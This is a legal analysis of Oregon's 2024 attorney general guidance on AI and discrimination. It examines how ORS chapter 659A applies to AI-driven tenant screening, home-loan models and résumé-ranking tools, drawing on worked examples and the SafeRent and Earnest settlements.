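# Ellen Rosenblum's guidance on AI and discrimination under the Oregon Equality Act

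## What the guidance says and the law it relies on

On 24 December 2024 Ellen Rosenblum, then attorney general of the US state of Oregon, published five pages of advice to businesses on how the state's existing laws apply to artificial intelligence. Oregon had no general statute on AI, but Rosenblum wanted companies to know that they could still break the law with an AI system. The Oregon Department of Justice's *What you should know about how Oregon's laws may affect your company's...* (2024) ("the guidance") deals mostly with consumer protection and privacy. One short paragraph near the end covers discrimination under the Oregon Equality Act, a law of 2007. Its only example is a loan-approval system that turns down qualified people from certain neighbourhoods or ethnic backgrounds, though nobody sets out to discriminate. Working out whether Oregon law covers such a case, and in which settings,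 takes more than one paragraph.

### Rosenblum and the occasion

Rosenblum issued the guidance a week before Dan Rayfield succeeded her as attorney general on 31 December 2024. A law-firm blog post, Regulatory Oversight's *Oregon AG Rosenblum Issues AI Guidance for Businesses* (2025), called it one of her last acts in office. In *A Farewell Message from AG Rosenblum* (2024), she counted eight years as a federal prosecutor, sixteen as a trial judge, six on the Oregon Court of Appeals and twelve and a half as attorney general, the first woman to hold the office. She had already worked on AI in 2023, when she co-led a letter in which attorneys general from all fifty states asked Congress for a commission to study how AI can be used to exploit children.

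In her press statement, reprinted in Legal Newsline's *AG Rosenblum Issues Guidance on AI for Oregon Businesses* (2025), Rosenblum wrote that firms that buy "off-the-shelf" AI and firms that build their own language models must all still comply with Oregon law. She called the regulation of AI "a work in progress" and expected the guidance to need updating after the 2025 legislative session or changes in federal law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon attorney general issues advice to businesses on use of AI* described two earlier state measures on AI, neither of which concerned discrimination by businesses. One was a law requiring election campaigns to disclose AI-manipulated images, video and audio. The other was an advisory council on the state's AI work, which Governor Tina Kotek appointed in 2023.

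Rosenblum seems to have thought of the guidance mainly as a privacy document. In her farewell message, she mentioned it under "Privacy", not "Civil Rights", writing that Oregon had just strengthened its privacy law when "along came the tsunami of AI". The department's index, *All Media Releases*, also lists it under privacy law.

### The argument about bias

The guidance opens with background on the technology, which contains its whole case for worrying about discrimination. The Oregon Department of Justice's lawyers first contrast older, "deterministic" computing, in which a given input could produce only one output, with "probabilistic" machine learning, in which the same input can lead to many outputs, some of which nobody anticipated. They derive concerns about fairness, accountability and trustworthiness from this unpredictability.

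This step is the weakest as an account of discrimination. It fits the products the lawyers name (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot) better than it fits a scoring model, which will normally give the same applicant the same score every time. In the guidance's own mortgage example, the problem is that the system refuses people *consistently*. A footnote on terminology has a similar problem. The lawyers decline to define AI precisely and use the word for new products that pass the Turing test, in which a machine must behave indistinguishably from a human. A chatbot might pass this test, but it could hardly be given to a mortgage model. This matters little legally, because the Oregon statutes forbid certain decisions whatever tool a business uses to make them, but a reader who took the footnote literally would conclude that the guidance excludes its own example.

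AI systems learn from datasets that contain human biases, the lawyers write, so a business that deploys one can treat whole demographic groups unfairly. They call this "especially troubling" in lending and hiring, where AI-driven decisions could deepen existing divides. They add that AI can create feedback loops that entrench discrimination and make errors harder to correct, but they do not explain how. *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025), from the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights, gives a fuller account. It describes a simulation of PredPol, a program that predicted where crime would occur. The program directed patrols to neighbourhoods that already appeared most often in police records. The patrols recorded more offences there, the researchers fed those offences back into the program, and it predicted still more crime in the same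 places. A lender's model can go wrong in a similar way, because an applicant it refuses never gets the chance to repay, so the lender's data never show that the refusal was a mistake.

The last problem is opacity. Consumers often cannot understand an AI system's decision, and sometimes the company that made the tool cannot explain it either, so people lack a clear way to challenge an unfair result. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, which makes it very hard to prove a motive. Proving a pattern requires figures on other applicants, which the business holds.

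### The Equality Act paragraph

In a four-sentence paragraph, the Oregon Department of Justice's lawyers write that the Oregon Equality Act, which they place in chapter 659A of the Oregon Revised Statutes (ORS), strengthened existing protections against discrimination. They write that the act makes it unlawful to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, national origin, marital status, age or disability, and that it extends these protections to housing and to public accommodations, which are places and services open to the public. As an example, they describe a rental management company whose AI system for approving mortgages consistently turns down creditworthy people from particular neighbourhoods or ethnic backgrounds, because it learned from historically biased data. Such a company, they write, "may violate the act".

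The example is strange because rental managers choose tenants and do not normally approve mortgages. The lawyers have combined two activities that chapter 659A treats in different provisions. Neighbourhood, one of the two grounds for refusal, is not on their list of protected traits. In this paragraph, the lawyers do not say whether a company can break the law without meaning to. They describe a case where old data is the only cause of the refusals, and they qualify the statement with "may".

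The guidance also doesn't address employment discrimination, although its background section lists hiring as a concern and mentions small businesses that use AI to review cover letters and résumés. Oregon law does have detailed provisions against discrimination by employers, in ORS 659A.030.

The Oregon Department of Justice's lawyers cover consumer protection more thoroughly than the Equality Act. They list seven kinds of possible violation under the Unlawful Trade Practices Act, Oregon's main consumer protection law, and cite a numbered subsection for each. For the Equality Act, they cite a whole chapter. The document's most quotable line, that the "novelty or complexity" of AI systems does not exempt them, is also in the trade practices part. It concerns the marketing, sale or use of AI under that act and is not authority for anything about discrimination.

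On that point, the lawyers write in their conclusion that Oregon's anti-discrimination laws "fully apply to AI models", and that a system may trigger those laws if it relies on discriminatory inputs or if it yields "biased outcomes" that hurt people "based on protected characteristics". The "or" suggests that a biased outcome can be enough by itself, without a discriminatory input or purpose. But "based on protected characteristics" suggests that intent may be required, since lawyers describe intentional discrimination in similar terms. The sentence leans towards liability for results but doesn't commit the department to it.

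The guidance is not legally binding. Rosenblum called it "advisory guidance" in her statement, and its closing note disclaims giving legal advice on any specific situation. It is also not a regulation, because ORS 659A.805 gives the power to make rules for chapter 659A to the head of the Bureau of Labor and Industries (BOLI), the agency that handles discrimination complaints. In her farewell, Rosenblum asked businesses to "read and follow this guidance", but a company that ignored it would be liable only if it broke the statutes behind it. A court could still find the attorney general's reading of those statutes persuasive.

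Early commentary said little about the discrimination section. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, covered the trade practices and privacy sections in some detail but only named the Equality Act. BakerHostetler's *Why Have One When Four Will Do?*, another law-firm note, repeated the mortgage example, including its mention of a rental company, without raising the question of intent. Jefferson Public Radio told its audience that the protections apply whether a machine or a human makes the decision. That is a fair summary of the guidance's conclusion, but it leaves open what a person has to prove in either case.

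### What the Oregon Equality Act is

Strictly, the name "Oregon Equality Act" covers much less than chapter 659A. Under ORS 659A.004, in the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Oregon Revised Statutes, Chapter 659A* (2025), it refers to amendments that legislators made in 2007 to 32 existing sections of Oregon law. Ten of those sections are in chapter 659A, and others cover subjects as varied as jury service and restrictive clauses in property deeds.

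The amendments were mainly meant to protect Oregonians from discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation or gender identity. In February 2006 Governor Ted Kulongoski set up a task force to study whether such protection was needed. Matt Kalmanson's *Staff Measure Summary* (2007), written for the state senate's judiciary committee, says the task force reported in December 2006 that this discrimination existed in Oregon and that laws against it had not harmed businesses. Many of the task force's recommendations went into Senate Bill 2. Kulongoski signed the bill in May 2007, along with another that created domestic partnerships for same-sex couples, according to JURIST's *Oregon gay rights bills signed into law* (2007). BOLI's *New Oregon Law Prohibits Employment Discrimination Based Upon Sexual Orientation* (2007), written for employers, notes that a number of cities and counties already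 had ordinances against such discrimination in employment. The act extended the protection statewide from 1 January 2008.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 2* (2007) added little to the law on race or religion. Oregon law already had sections on jobs, housing and public accommodations, each with a list of forbidden grounds for discrimination. Legislators added "sexual orientation" to each list and defined it to include gender identity, which became a separate item in 2021. So the guidance's statement that the act "extends these protections to housing and public accommodations" is right for sexual orientation but wrong for race and national origin, the traits at stake in the mortgage example, because the law already protected those traits in both areas.

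The strict definition also awkwardly excludes ORS 659A.425 from the Oregon Equality Act, because the section is not on the list in ORS 659A.004. Of everything in the chapter, this section comes closest to the guidance's discussion of biased outcomes. It allows a court or BOLI's commissioner to find a violation where a landlord applies the same policy to everyone and the policy harms a protected class more than people generally. Legislators enacted an earlier version in 2003, amended it through Senate Bill 2 in 2007, repealed it later that year and passed the present section in 2008. Rosenblum's lawyers evidently used "Oregon Equality Act" to mean the whole chapter, and the guidance only makes sense on that reading.

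Their list of ten traits needs more care, because a business could rely on it. It matches, item for item, the declaration of policy in ORS 659A.006, where the Oregon Legislative Assembly recognised a civil right to jobs, housing and public accommodations free of discrimination. The sections that actually prohibit conduct have lists of their own:

| Setting | Main sections | Difference from the guidance's ten traits |
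|---|---|---|
| Employment | ORS 659A.030; 659A.112 for disability | Adds expunged juvenile records; covers age from 18 |
| Public accommodations | ORS 659A.403; 659A.142 for disability | Same traits, with age limited to people who are "of age" |
| Housing and home loans | ORS 659A.421; 659A.145 for disability | Adds familial status and source of income; omits age |

Readers of the guidance are most likely to go wrong on the law in the housing row. Familial status means, roughly, living with children under 18, being pregnant or in the process of gaining custody of a child. Source of income includes federal rent subsidies and other housing assistance (the 2007 text excluded the federal subsidies, but legislators later reversed that). A landlord whose screening software marks down applicants with housing vouchers therefore has a problem under ORS 659A.421, though the guidance's list omits source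 of income. The list does include age, but a loan model that disfavours older borrowers does not violate ORS 659A.421 on that ground.

### Intent, effect and proxies

Explaining what the guidance leaves open requires three terms. The first, *intentional discrimination*, also called disparate treatment in US law, is treating someone worse because of a protected trait. An employer can discriminate this way through software. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights cites the tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose hiring program automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, according to the federal agency that sued the company.

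*Adverse impact*, or disparate impact, is disproportionate harm to a protected class from an equally applied rule, whatever the rule's purpose. One example is a hospital tool that researchers examined in 2019, which scored patients' health risks to decide who should get extra care. Its developers had trained it on insurance claims without explicit information on race, and it estimated risk from expected medical spending. Black patients with high needs had spent less than comparable white patients because they had less access to care, so the tool rated them healthier than they were and recommended too little care for them.

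A *proxy* is a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait. New Jersey's example is a landlord who screens for applicants with individual taxpayer identification numbers instead of Social Security numbers. Only certain immigrants can get these taxpayer numbers, so the landlord is in effect sorting by national origin. The landlord chooses the proxy knowingly, and the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights classes the case as disparate treatment. A machine-learning model may use a proxy that nobody knowingly chose. If past lenders avoided certain neighbourhoods because of who lived there, a model trained on their decisions can learn the pattern from addresses alone. Oregon's mortgage example appears to be of this kind, so it is much easier to describe as adverse impact than as intentional discrimination.

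The attorneys general's offices in Massachusetts and New Jersey said more about unintended discrimination. In April 2024 the Massachusetts Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection...* also gave discrimination a single paragraph, but its lawyers wrote that the state's ban includes results with the "purpose or effect" of disadvantaging a protected group, and cited a 2012 decision of the state's highest court. Oregon's lawyers probably knew this text, since their "novelty or complexity" sentence closely resembles one in it, but Oregon's guidance has no counterpart to "purpose or effect". New Jersey went furthest. In January 2025, two weeks after Rosenblum's guidance, the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Platkin and Division on Civil Rights Announce New Guidance* (2025) introduced a document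 wholly about algorithmic discrimination. In it the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights states that a business can violate the law "even if it has no intent to discriminate", and even if another company built the tool. A tool that disproportionately harms a protected class is unlawful unless it serves a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest that no less discriminatory alternative would achieve, and whether the business tested the tool for bias can count as evidence. New Jersey's lawyers could apply this test to employers, landlords, lenders and shops alike because they read one statute as covering effects in all of those settings. Oregon's legislature put its test for equally applied policies in ORS 659A.425, which covers only residential tenancies.

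## Housing and lending: when a screening or loan model breaks the law

### Renting

A landlord who uses screening software has to comply with two Oregon provisions. One of them, ORS 659A.421(2), forbids refusing to rent, offering worse terms, or otherwise making a home unavailable "because of" race, sex, national origin, source of income or another listed trait. If the software takes one of these traits as an input and marks applicants down for it, the landlord violates this provision just as they would by screening applicants that way themselves.

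Oregon law makes exceptions for landlords who refuse an applicant because of past conduct or inability to pay the rent. In judging ability to pay, the landlord must take into account the value of any housing assistance, which a scoring system can easily fail to do. Suppose a score relies on credit history and ignores the applicant's housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of the rent. A landlord who refuses the applicant based on that score can hardly rely on the inability-to-pay exception. But the applicant still has to show that the refusal was "because of" source of income, and the landlord will reply that anyone with the same credit record would have been refused too.

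ORS 659A.425 gives the applicant a way around that reply. A court or BOLI's commissioner may find a violation of ORS 659A.421 if two elements are present:

1. The landlord applied a "facially neutral housing policy" to a member of a protected class, in a residential tenancy under the state's landlord-tenant law (ORS chapter 90).
2. The policy harmed members of that class more than it harmed people generally.

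The definition of such a policy expressly includes a "screening or admission criterion" that applies equally to everyone, which easily covers a score with a cut-off. Motive is not part of either element.

The court or commissioner must also consider the significance of the impact, the importance and necessity of the landlord's business purpose, and the availability of less discriminatory ways to achieve it. These factors bear on both whether there was a violation and what the remedy should be. Legislators did not rank them or say who has to prove what, and the word "may" leaves the decision-maker a good deal of discretion.

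ORS 90.390, a provision of the landlord-tenant law, refers to ORS 659A.425. In the version printed in the Oregon Legislature's *2013 Oregon Revised Statutes* (2013), a tenant may prove that a landlord discriminated by showing that a neutral policy had an adverse impact.

There is very little case law. The Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statutes Annotations Chapter 659A*, an official digest of court decisions, lists none under ORS 659A.425, only a 2020 law review article. Such digests are selective, so a trial court or BOLI may have applied the section in a case not listed there.

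### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a landlord receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them from people who would pay with housing vouchers, and screens them with a credit-based score that ignores vouchers. A second model, which counts the voucher as income, would select tenants with the same default rate.

| | Voucher holders (200) | Other applicants (800) | Everyone (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
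| First model: approved | 90 (45%) | 600 (75%) | 690 (69%) |
| First model: refused | 110 (55%) | 200 (25%) | 310 (31%) |
| Second model: approved | 130 (65%) | 610 (76.25%) | 740 (74%) |
| Second model: refused | 70 (35%) | 190 (23.75%) | 260 (26%) |

Both elements are present under the first model. The landlord applied the same score to everyone, and it excluded 55% of voucher holders, compared with 31% of all applicants.

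The size of the disparity depends on the comparison group. ORS 659A.425 compares the protected class with "persons generally", which, read literally, includes the class itself. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 applicants held vouchers and each group's approval rate stayed the same. The landlord would then refuse 490 people, or 49%, and the gap between voucher holders and all applicants would shrink from 24 percentage points to 6. The gap between voucher holders and other applicants would stay at 30 points. BOLI used that second comparison in a proposed rule, *Division 5 Discrimination* (2008), which based the test on whether a policy affected a class at a significantly higher rate than non-members. A court could read the statute the same way, but its wording doesn't require it.

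On the first factor, the impact looks significant. At the overall refusal rate of 31%, the landlord would have refused 62 voucher holders instead of 110, a difference of 48 households. The statute sets no numerical threshold for the size of the gap or the number of applicants. The same percentages from a building with 20 voucher applicants (11 refusals) would be much weaker evidence, since a few unusual applications could account for them.

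The second factor partly favours the landlord. Collecting rent is plainly an important purpose, and credit history may help predict who will pay. It is less clear that the landlord needs this score for voucher holders, because a public agency pays much of their rent. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented tenants in a similar case, puts the agency's average share at over 73%. At 73% of a $1,500 rent, the agency would pay $1,095 and the tenant $405. An old credit card debt is presumably a weaker predictor of whether someone will pay $405 than of whether they will pay $1,500.

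The second model makes the landlord's position much worse on the third factor because it approves 40 more voucher holders and ten more other applicants at the same default rate. The landlord might say that nobody offered this model when they bought the first one. The statute refers only to the "availability" of alternatives, so a court would have to decide whether that means available on the market or to this landlord at the time.

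I would expect a tenant to win on these numbers, though a court would have discretion to decide otherwise.

If the landlord switched to the second model, a tenant could still bring a challenge, because the landlord would refuse 35% of voucher holders compared with 26% of applicants generally. But the impact would be smaller, and the tenant would need to identify a third model that reduced it further.

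### The SafeRent settlement

A lawsuit over a score of this kind ended in federal court in Massachusetts about five weeks before Rosenblum's guidance. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, two Black women with housing vouchers, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, sued the screening company SafeRent and a property manager in May 2022. SafeRent scored applicants from 200 to 800. It relied heavily on credit and eviction records and did not consider vouchers. The plaintiffs alleged that Black and Hispanic voucher holders got disproportionately low scores and lost homes as a result.

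In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley rejected SafeRent's argument that the federal Fair Housing Act did not apply to it, and held that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to pursue their adverse impact claims under federal and state law. She dismissed their claim against SafeRent under the Massachusetts consumer protection statute.

SafeRent then settled for up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.175 million for rejected applicants. It also agreed that for at least five years it would stop giving landlords "approve" or "decline" recommendations on voucher holders based on its score, unless civil rights experts had validated the model for fairness. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) adds that landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher.

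Kelley approved the settlement on 20 November 2024. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) permanently dismissed the claims against SafeRent and stated that nothing in the settlement is an admission of liability. So the court never decided whether the score had the alleged effect, whether SafeRent could justify it, or whether a better model existed. An Oregon court would have to weigh all three questions under ORS 659A.425. The Clearinghouse recorded no further developments as of May 2025.

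Similar tenants would have a simpler case in Oregon in one respect. The federal act does not protect source of income, so the federal claim in *SafeRent* had to show a racial disparity. Oregon's effects test explicitly covers source of income, so a voucher holder of any race could rely on figures like those in the worked example.

### The guidance's mortgage example

If the rental management company in the guidance's example does make home loans, the relevant provision is ORS 659A.421(3), which bars businesses that deal in residential property or home loans from discriminating "because of" the same traits, either by withholding a transaction or by setting worse terms. It covers loans to buy, build, improve, repair or maintain a home, and loans secured by one. BOLI also invites complaints about home financing on its public page, *What is fair housing?*

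The express effects test in ORS 659A.425 does not cover these loans. The statute defines a "real property transaction" as one that involves renting or leasing a home under ORS chapter 90, and it repeats the limit to residential tenancies in the test's two elements.

The background section of the Oregon Department of Justice's guidance mentions a rental management company that screens lease applications with AI, which would have made a better example. If the guidance had described that company's system consistently refusing qualified tenants of some ethnic backgrounds, ORS 659A.425 would have directly supported the example. The biased training data would have been irrelevant because the statute concerns a policy's effect, not how the policy came about.

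The example's two grounds of refusal also need different treatment. "Ethnic backgrounds" fall under race or national origin, which chapter 659A defines to include ancestry. Neighbourhood is only a proxy, so a lender does not violate ORS 659A.421 merely by avoiding a flood-prone district. An applicant would have to show that the lender used the district as a stand-in for race, which would be intentional discrimination, or that the refusals fell disproportionately on a protected class. The second argument helps only if adverse impact without intent is enough to violate the statute.

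### Is unintended bias in a home-loan model enough?

BOLI's rule on housing complaints, OAR 839-005-0206, first gives two ways to establish intentional discrimination. One requires that the respondent discriminated "knowingly and purposefully". The other requires that the respondent treated someone differently because of a protected trait and without a legitimate reason. A lender whose model used ethnicity as an input could meet the second test without being hostile to anyone. A model that learned a racial pattern from addresses is harder to classify as intentional discrimination, because nobody chose race as a reason.

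The second route could still be a problem for a lender that does not understand its own model. Once an applicant has evidence that they were treated worse than comparable people and that the protected trait was a motivating factor, the lender has to offer a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason. If it offers none, BOLI will conclude that there is substantial evidence of discrimination. A low score from the model may be a weak reason if the lender can't say what lowered it. However, the applicant keeps the burden of proof throughout, and a lender that can point to the applicant's debts or income will usually have a legitimate reason.

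BOLI treats adverse impact more narrowly in the same rule, introducing the test "for the purposes of interpreting ORS 90.390", the landlord-tenant provision. Its 2008 proposal applied adverse impact to housing complaints under ORS 659A.421 generally, without limiting it to tenancies. The current wording suggests that BOLI moved away from that position, but the proposal is weak evidence that BOLI ever adopted it. Disability is a partial exception, since BOLI states elsewhere in the rule that disability discrimination in housing need not be intentional and can include adverse impact.

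No decision in the official annotations settles the question. The closest in subject is *Ricard v. Klamath Falls Forest Estates HOA* (2023), in which the Oregon Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of a claim because the plaintiffs had no evidence of discrimination based on their source of income. The annotation does not mention adverse impact.

A lender's best argument starts from the structure of the statute. Legislators wrote an effects test, ORS 659A.425, that covers tenancies but not loans. They would hardly have needed it if "because of" in ORS 659A.421 already covered unintended effects. The history also helps the lender. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 725* (2007) repealed an earlier effects test, and a 2008 bill restored it. In *HB 3639 B Staff Measure Summary* (2008), Marjorie Taylor, a legislative committee administrator, listed the test's "inadvertent deletion" among the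 issues discussed on the 2008 bill. People who thought the deletion had to be repaired presumably believed it had changed the law.

The applicant can answer that under the wording of ORS 659A.425, a court that finds an unjustified adverse impact finds a violation of ORS 659A.421. So at least in tenancies, a landlord can violate a ban on decisions made "because of" race without intending to discriminate. It would be odd if "because of" required intent in the next subsection, on loans. On this view, ORS 659A.425 explains how to prove one kind of case and does not rule out others.

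Federal law gives the applicant a second argument. Taylor (2008) explains in *HB 3639 A Staff Measure Summary* that the 2007 bill was meant to make Oregon's fair housing statutes "substantially equivalent" to federal law, and that the 2008 bill followed requests from the federal housing department. The federal Fair Housing Act's provision on home loans is worded almost identically to Oregon's, and the US Supreme Court held in 2015 that the act allows adverse-impact claims. An Oregon court that wanted the two laws to match could read ORS 659A.421(3) to allow those claims too.

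Both applicants and lenders can cite the Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 3639* (2008). The bill restored the effects test and also edited the subsection on loans, changing "for securing" residential real estate to "secured by", the federal wording. An applicant can argue that this edit shows an effort to copy federal law. The lender can reply that legislators revised the loan provision and still restored the effects test only for tenancies. Taylor also described the deleted test as "unrelated to federal equivalency", which makes it harder to argue that matching federal law required an effects test everywhere.

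On the state statute alone, the lender seems to have the better argument, mainly because the restriction to tenancies is so explicit. But BOLI's *OAR 839-005-0195* also lets people file complaints with the bureau under the federal Fair Housing Act, so a mortgage applicant with evidence of racial impact can make a federal claim regardless of what ORS 659A.421(3) means. Federal agencies have since retreated from adverse-impact enforcement, which affects who is likely to pursue such a claim. The state question matters most for traits that Oregon protects and the federal act does not list, such as marital status and source of income. If a home-loan model unintentionally disfavours unmarried borrowers, they may have no claim under any other housing law.

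The guidance's "may violate the act" is therefore defensible for a mortgage lender, but the guidance does not mention the real legal doubt about loans. A business reading the example would reasonably assume that Oregon's rule for loans was as clear as its rule for tenancies.

### The Earnest settlement

On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations. According to her office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the central allegation was that Earnest failed to mitigate the risk that its AI underwriting models would disproportionately harm non-white and non-citizen consumers.

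One disputed input, the cohort default rate, resembles the neighbourhood in Oregon's example. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* reports an allegation about this rate, which measures how often a college's former students default on their loans. A lender that uses it judges applicants partly by where they studied. If Black and Hispanic students more often attend colleges with high default rates, the rate can partly reflect race even though the lender never asks about it. Campbell's office also objected to "knockout rules". ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes these as part of a three-stage algorithmic process that Earnest had used since 2014.

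The allegations covered Earnest's management of its models as well as their inputs. According to the National Law Review, Campbell's office alleged that the company failed to assess its models for discriminatory effects and did not properly oversee how staff could override them. Earnest agreed to improve its governance and, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025), to report regularly on its compliance.

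The settlement was an "assurance of discontinuance", which DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) describes as a substitute for a court order. No judge ruled on whether the models had an unlawful effect. Campbell relied on her state's consumer protection act and the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, rather than the laws in Oregon's example. An ordinary student loan would fall outside ORS 659A.421(3) because it is neither used to pay for a home nor secured by one.

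## Hiring and public accommodations: where intent matters and where it does not

Oregon's legislators wrote an effects test for tenancies but not for home loans. The hiring statute also lacks a general effects test, though BOLI has adopted one by rule. For shops, banks and other public accommodations, BOLI's effects test covers only disability, and federal courts have required proof of intent for other traits.

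### Proving intent in a hiring case

ORS 659A.030 forbids employers from refusing to hire someone "because of" race, sex, age or another listed trait. It applies to anyone with at least one employee, so it covers the small businesses that the guidance describes as using AI to review cover letters.

BOLI recognises the same two kinds of intentional discrimination in hiring as in housing, under Oregon Administrative Rule 839-005-0010, *Discrimination Theories*. A manager who told a résumé-ranking tool to reject women would fit the *specific intent* theory. If recruiters routinely advanced men with low scores but not women with the same scores, the *unequal treatment* theory could apply even if nobody expressed a preference for men.

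The employer will usually offer another reason, such as a lack of experience. BOLI can still find substantial evidence of discrimination if that reason is a *pretext*. For example, an employer might claim to have rejected everyone who scored below 70 when its records show that it interviewed men who scored 65. BOLI can also find *mixed motives*, where the employer's reason was genuine but the protected trait was also a motivating factor. That could cover a model that uses sex as one of forty inputs, even if the other thirty-nine concern skills and experience.

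An employer that can't explain its tool's scores may do worse in federal court than in state court. In *Callan* (1986), listed in the Oregon Legislature's annotations, the Oregon Court of Appeals held that the burden stays with the plaintiff when the only issue is whether the allegation or the employer's denial is correct. In *Livingston* (2008), a federal court in Oregon held that once a plaintiff in federal court has made an initial case, the employer must establish a legitimate reason for its decision.

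The final decision-maker may also be unaware of the discrimination. Suppose a recruiter deliberately adjusts a filter to exclude older applicants, and the hiring manager sees only the resulting shortlist. In *Ossanna v. Nike* (2018), a case about retaliation against a whistleblower, the Court of Appeals held that a subordinate's wrongful motive can be attributed to an independent decision-maker. The same reasoning would make it hard for the employer to rely on the manager's ignorance.

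### Adverse impact and a résumé-ranking tool

BOLI's third theory, adverse impact, expressly requires no proof of intent. Apart from showing that the law covers the employer, a complainant needs evidence of three things:

1. The employer had a standard or policy that it applied equally.
2. The standard screened out or otherwise affected members of a protected class "at a significantly higher rate" than non-members.
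3. The complainant belongs to that class, and the employer's use of the standard harmed them.

A minimum score is clearly a standard. A ranking without a cut-off is probably one too if recruiters read only the first few pages of results, because the rule also covers standards that "otherwise" affect a class.

Language models complicate the first element because they can give the same résumé different scores on different runs. An employer might argue that it therefore had no equally applied standard. This defence would be risky because it would admit that the employer treated identical applicants differently, and the employer would then need a legitimate reason for doing so.

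The third element excludes people whom the tool did not harm. If a hospital requires a nursing licence, it would have rejected an applicant without one whatever score the tool gave her.

In a hypothetical example, an employer uses a tool to decide which of 270 applicants a recruiter will consider.

| | Women (120) | Men (150) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 48 (40%) | 90 (60%) |
| Screened out | 72 (60%) | 60 (40%) |

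Women pass at 0.67 times the rate of men. Under the federal "four-fifths" rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The employer would need to pass 58 women, ten more than it did, to bring the ratio above 0.8.

BOLI's rule has no such threshold and is based on the rate at which the tool screens people out, which is 1.5 times as high for women as for men. The rule doesn't define "significantly," but the disparity would be hard to dismiss as chance. If sex made no difference, one would expect about 61 of the 138 people who passed to be women. The gap in pass rates is about 3.3 standard deviations, and a gap that large would arise by chance roughly once in a thousand times.

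The federal ratio can be misleading in a small applicant pool. If 4 of 10 women and 9 of 15 men passed, the ratio would be 0.67, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.83. The ratio can also hide a disparity when most people pass. If a tool passes 90% of women and 98% of men, the ratio is 0.92, yet the tool rejects women at five times the rate of men. With enough applicants, the women would have a good argument under BOLI's wording even though the employer met the four-fifths rule. Men could bring the same kind of claim against a tool that favoured women.

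### The federal benchmark in 2026

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines also tell employers how to show that a test with an adverse impact is related to the job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination, now plans to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's July 2026 agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, without changing how other agencies apply the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the proposal was with the White House for review.

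In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone. Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office would limit adverse-impact claims to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". It would also presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job.

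None of this changes Oregon's rule. Even with the guidelines gone, an employer would be unwise to stop measuring disparities, because BOLI's test never depended on the four-fifths threshold. The federal change matters more for the employer's defence, because Oregon courts have little law of their own on how to justify a hiring tool.

### How an employer can justify the tool

BOLI's hiring rule on adverse impact, unlike the effects test for rentals, does not mention business purpose or less discriminatory alternatives. Read literally, it would bar a warehouse from requiring a forklift licence if fewer women than men held one. A court would probably want a way to distinguish that requirement from an arbitrary one.

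ORS 659A.030 has a defence for a "bona fide occupational qualification", a requirement reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. Oregon's courts have long put the burden of proving it on the employer. In a 1984 case about Portland's maximum hiring age for firefighters, the Oregon Supreme Court held that the blanket limit did not qualify and that economic justifications, such as the effect on pension plans, do not count. An employer could hardly rely on this defence merely because its tool saved recruiters' time. The defence also suits an explicit requirement, such as an age limit, better than a score that combines hundreds of features of a résumé.

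Federal law has a more suitable test. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, and the applicant can then show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows (2026) writes that the central question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

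Employers would struggle to answer that question for many résumé tools. A model trained on the résumés of past hires learns which applicants resemble those hires, and that resemblance may have little to do with job performance. Comparing scores with later job performance would provide better evidence, although the employer, like a lender, would have no data on the people it rejected. It would also help to test whether dropping an input, such as an unexplained gap in employment, narrowed the disparity without making the scores less accurate.

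An Oregon court might instead borrow from the state's education law. In *Nakashima v. Board of Education* (2008), annotated in the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 659*, the Oregon Supreme Court held that a policy with a disparate impact must "clearly be reasonably necessary" for the existence or administration of the programme involved. The case arose under a different statute, ORS 659.850, but it shows that Oregon courts can apply an effects test without finding every disparity unlawful.

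### Whether a court would accept BOLI's rule

The official annotations list no Oregon appellate decision on whether ORS 659A.030 covers adverse impact, and the two closest federal trial decisions differ. In *Forsberg* (1985), the court dismissed a sex discrimination claim because the plaintiff had not alleged intent, but it allowed the plaintiff to amend the claim. In *John v. Georgia-Pacific* (1988), the court treated adverse impact as an arguable theory, without holding that Oregon law allows it, and rejected an age-based claim for lack of evidence. All four employees dismissed after an investigation were over 40, but the plaintiff had not shown that the company spared younger workers who did the same thing.

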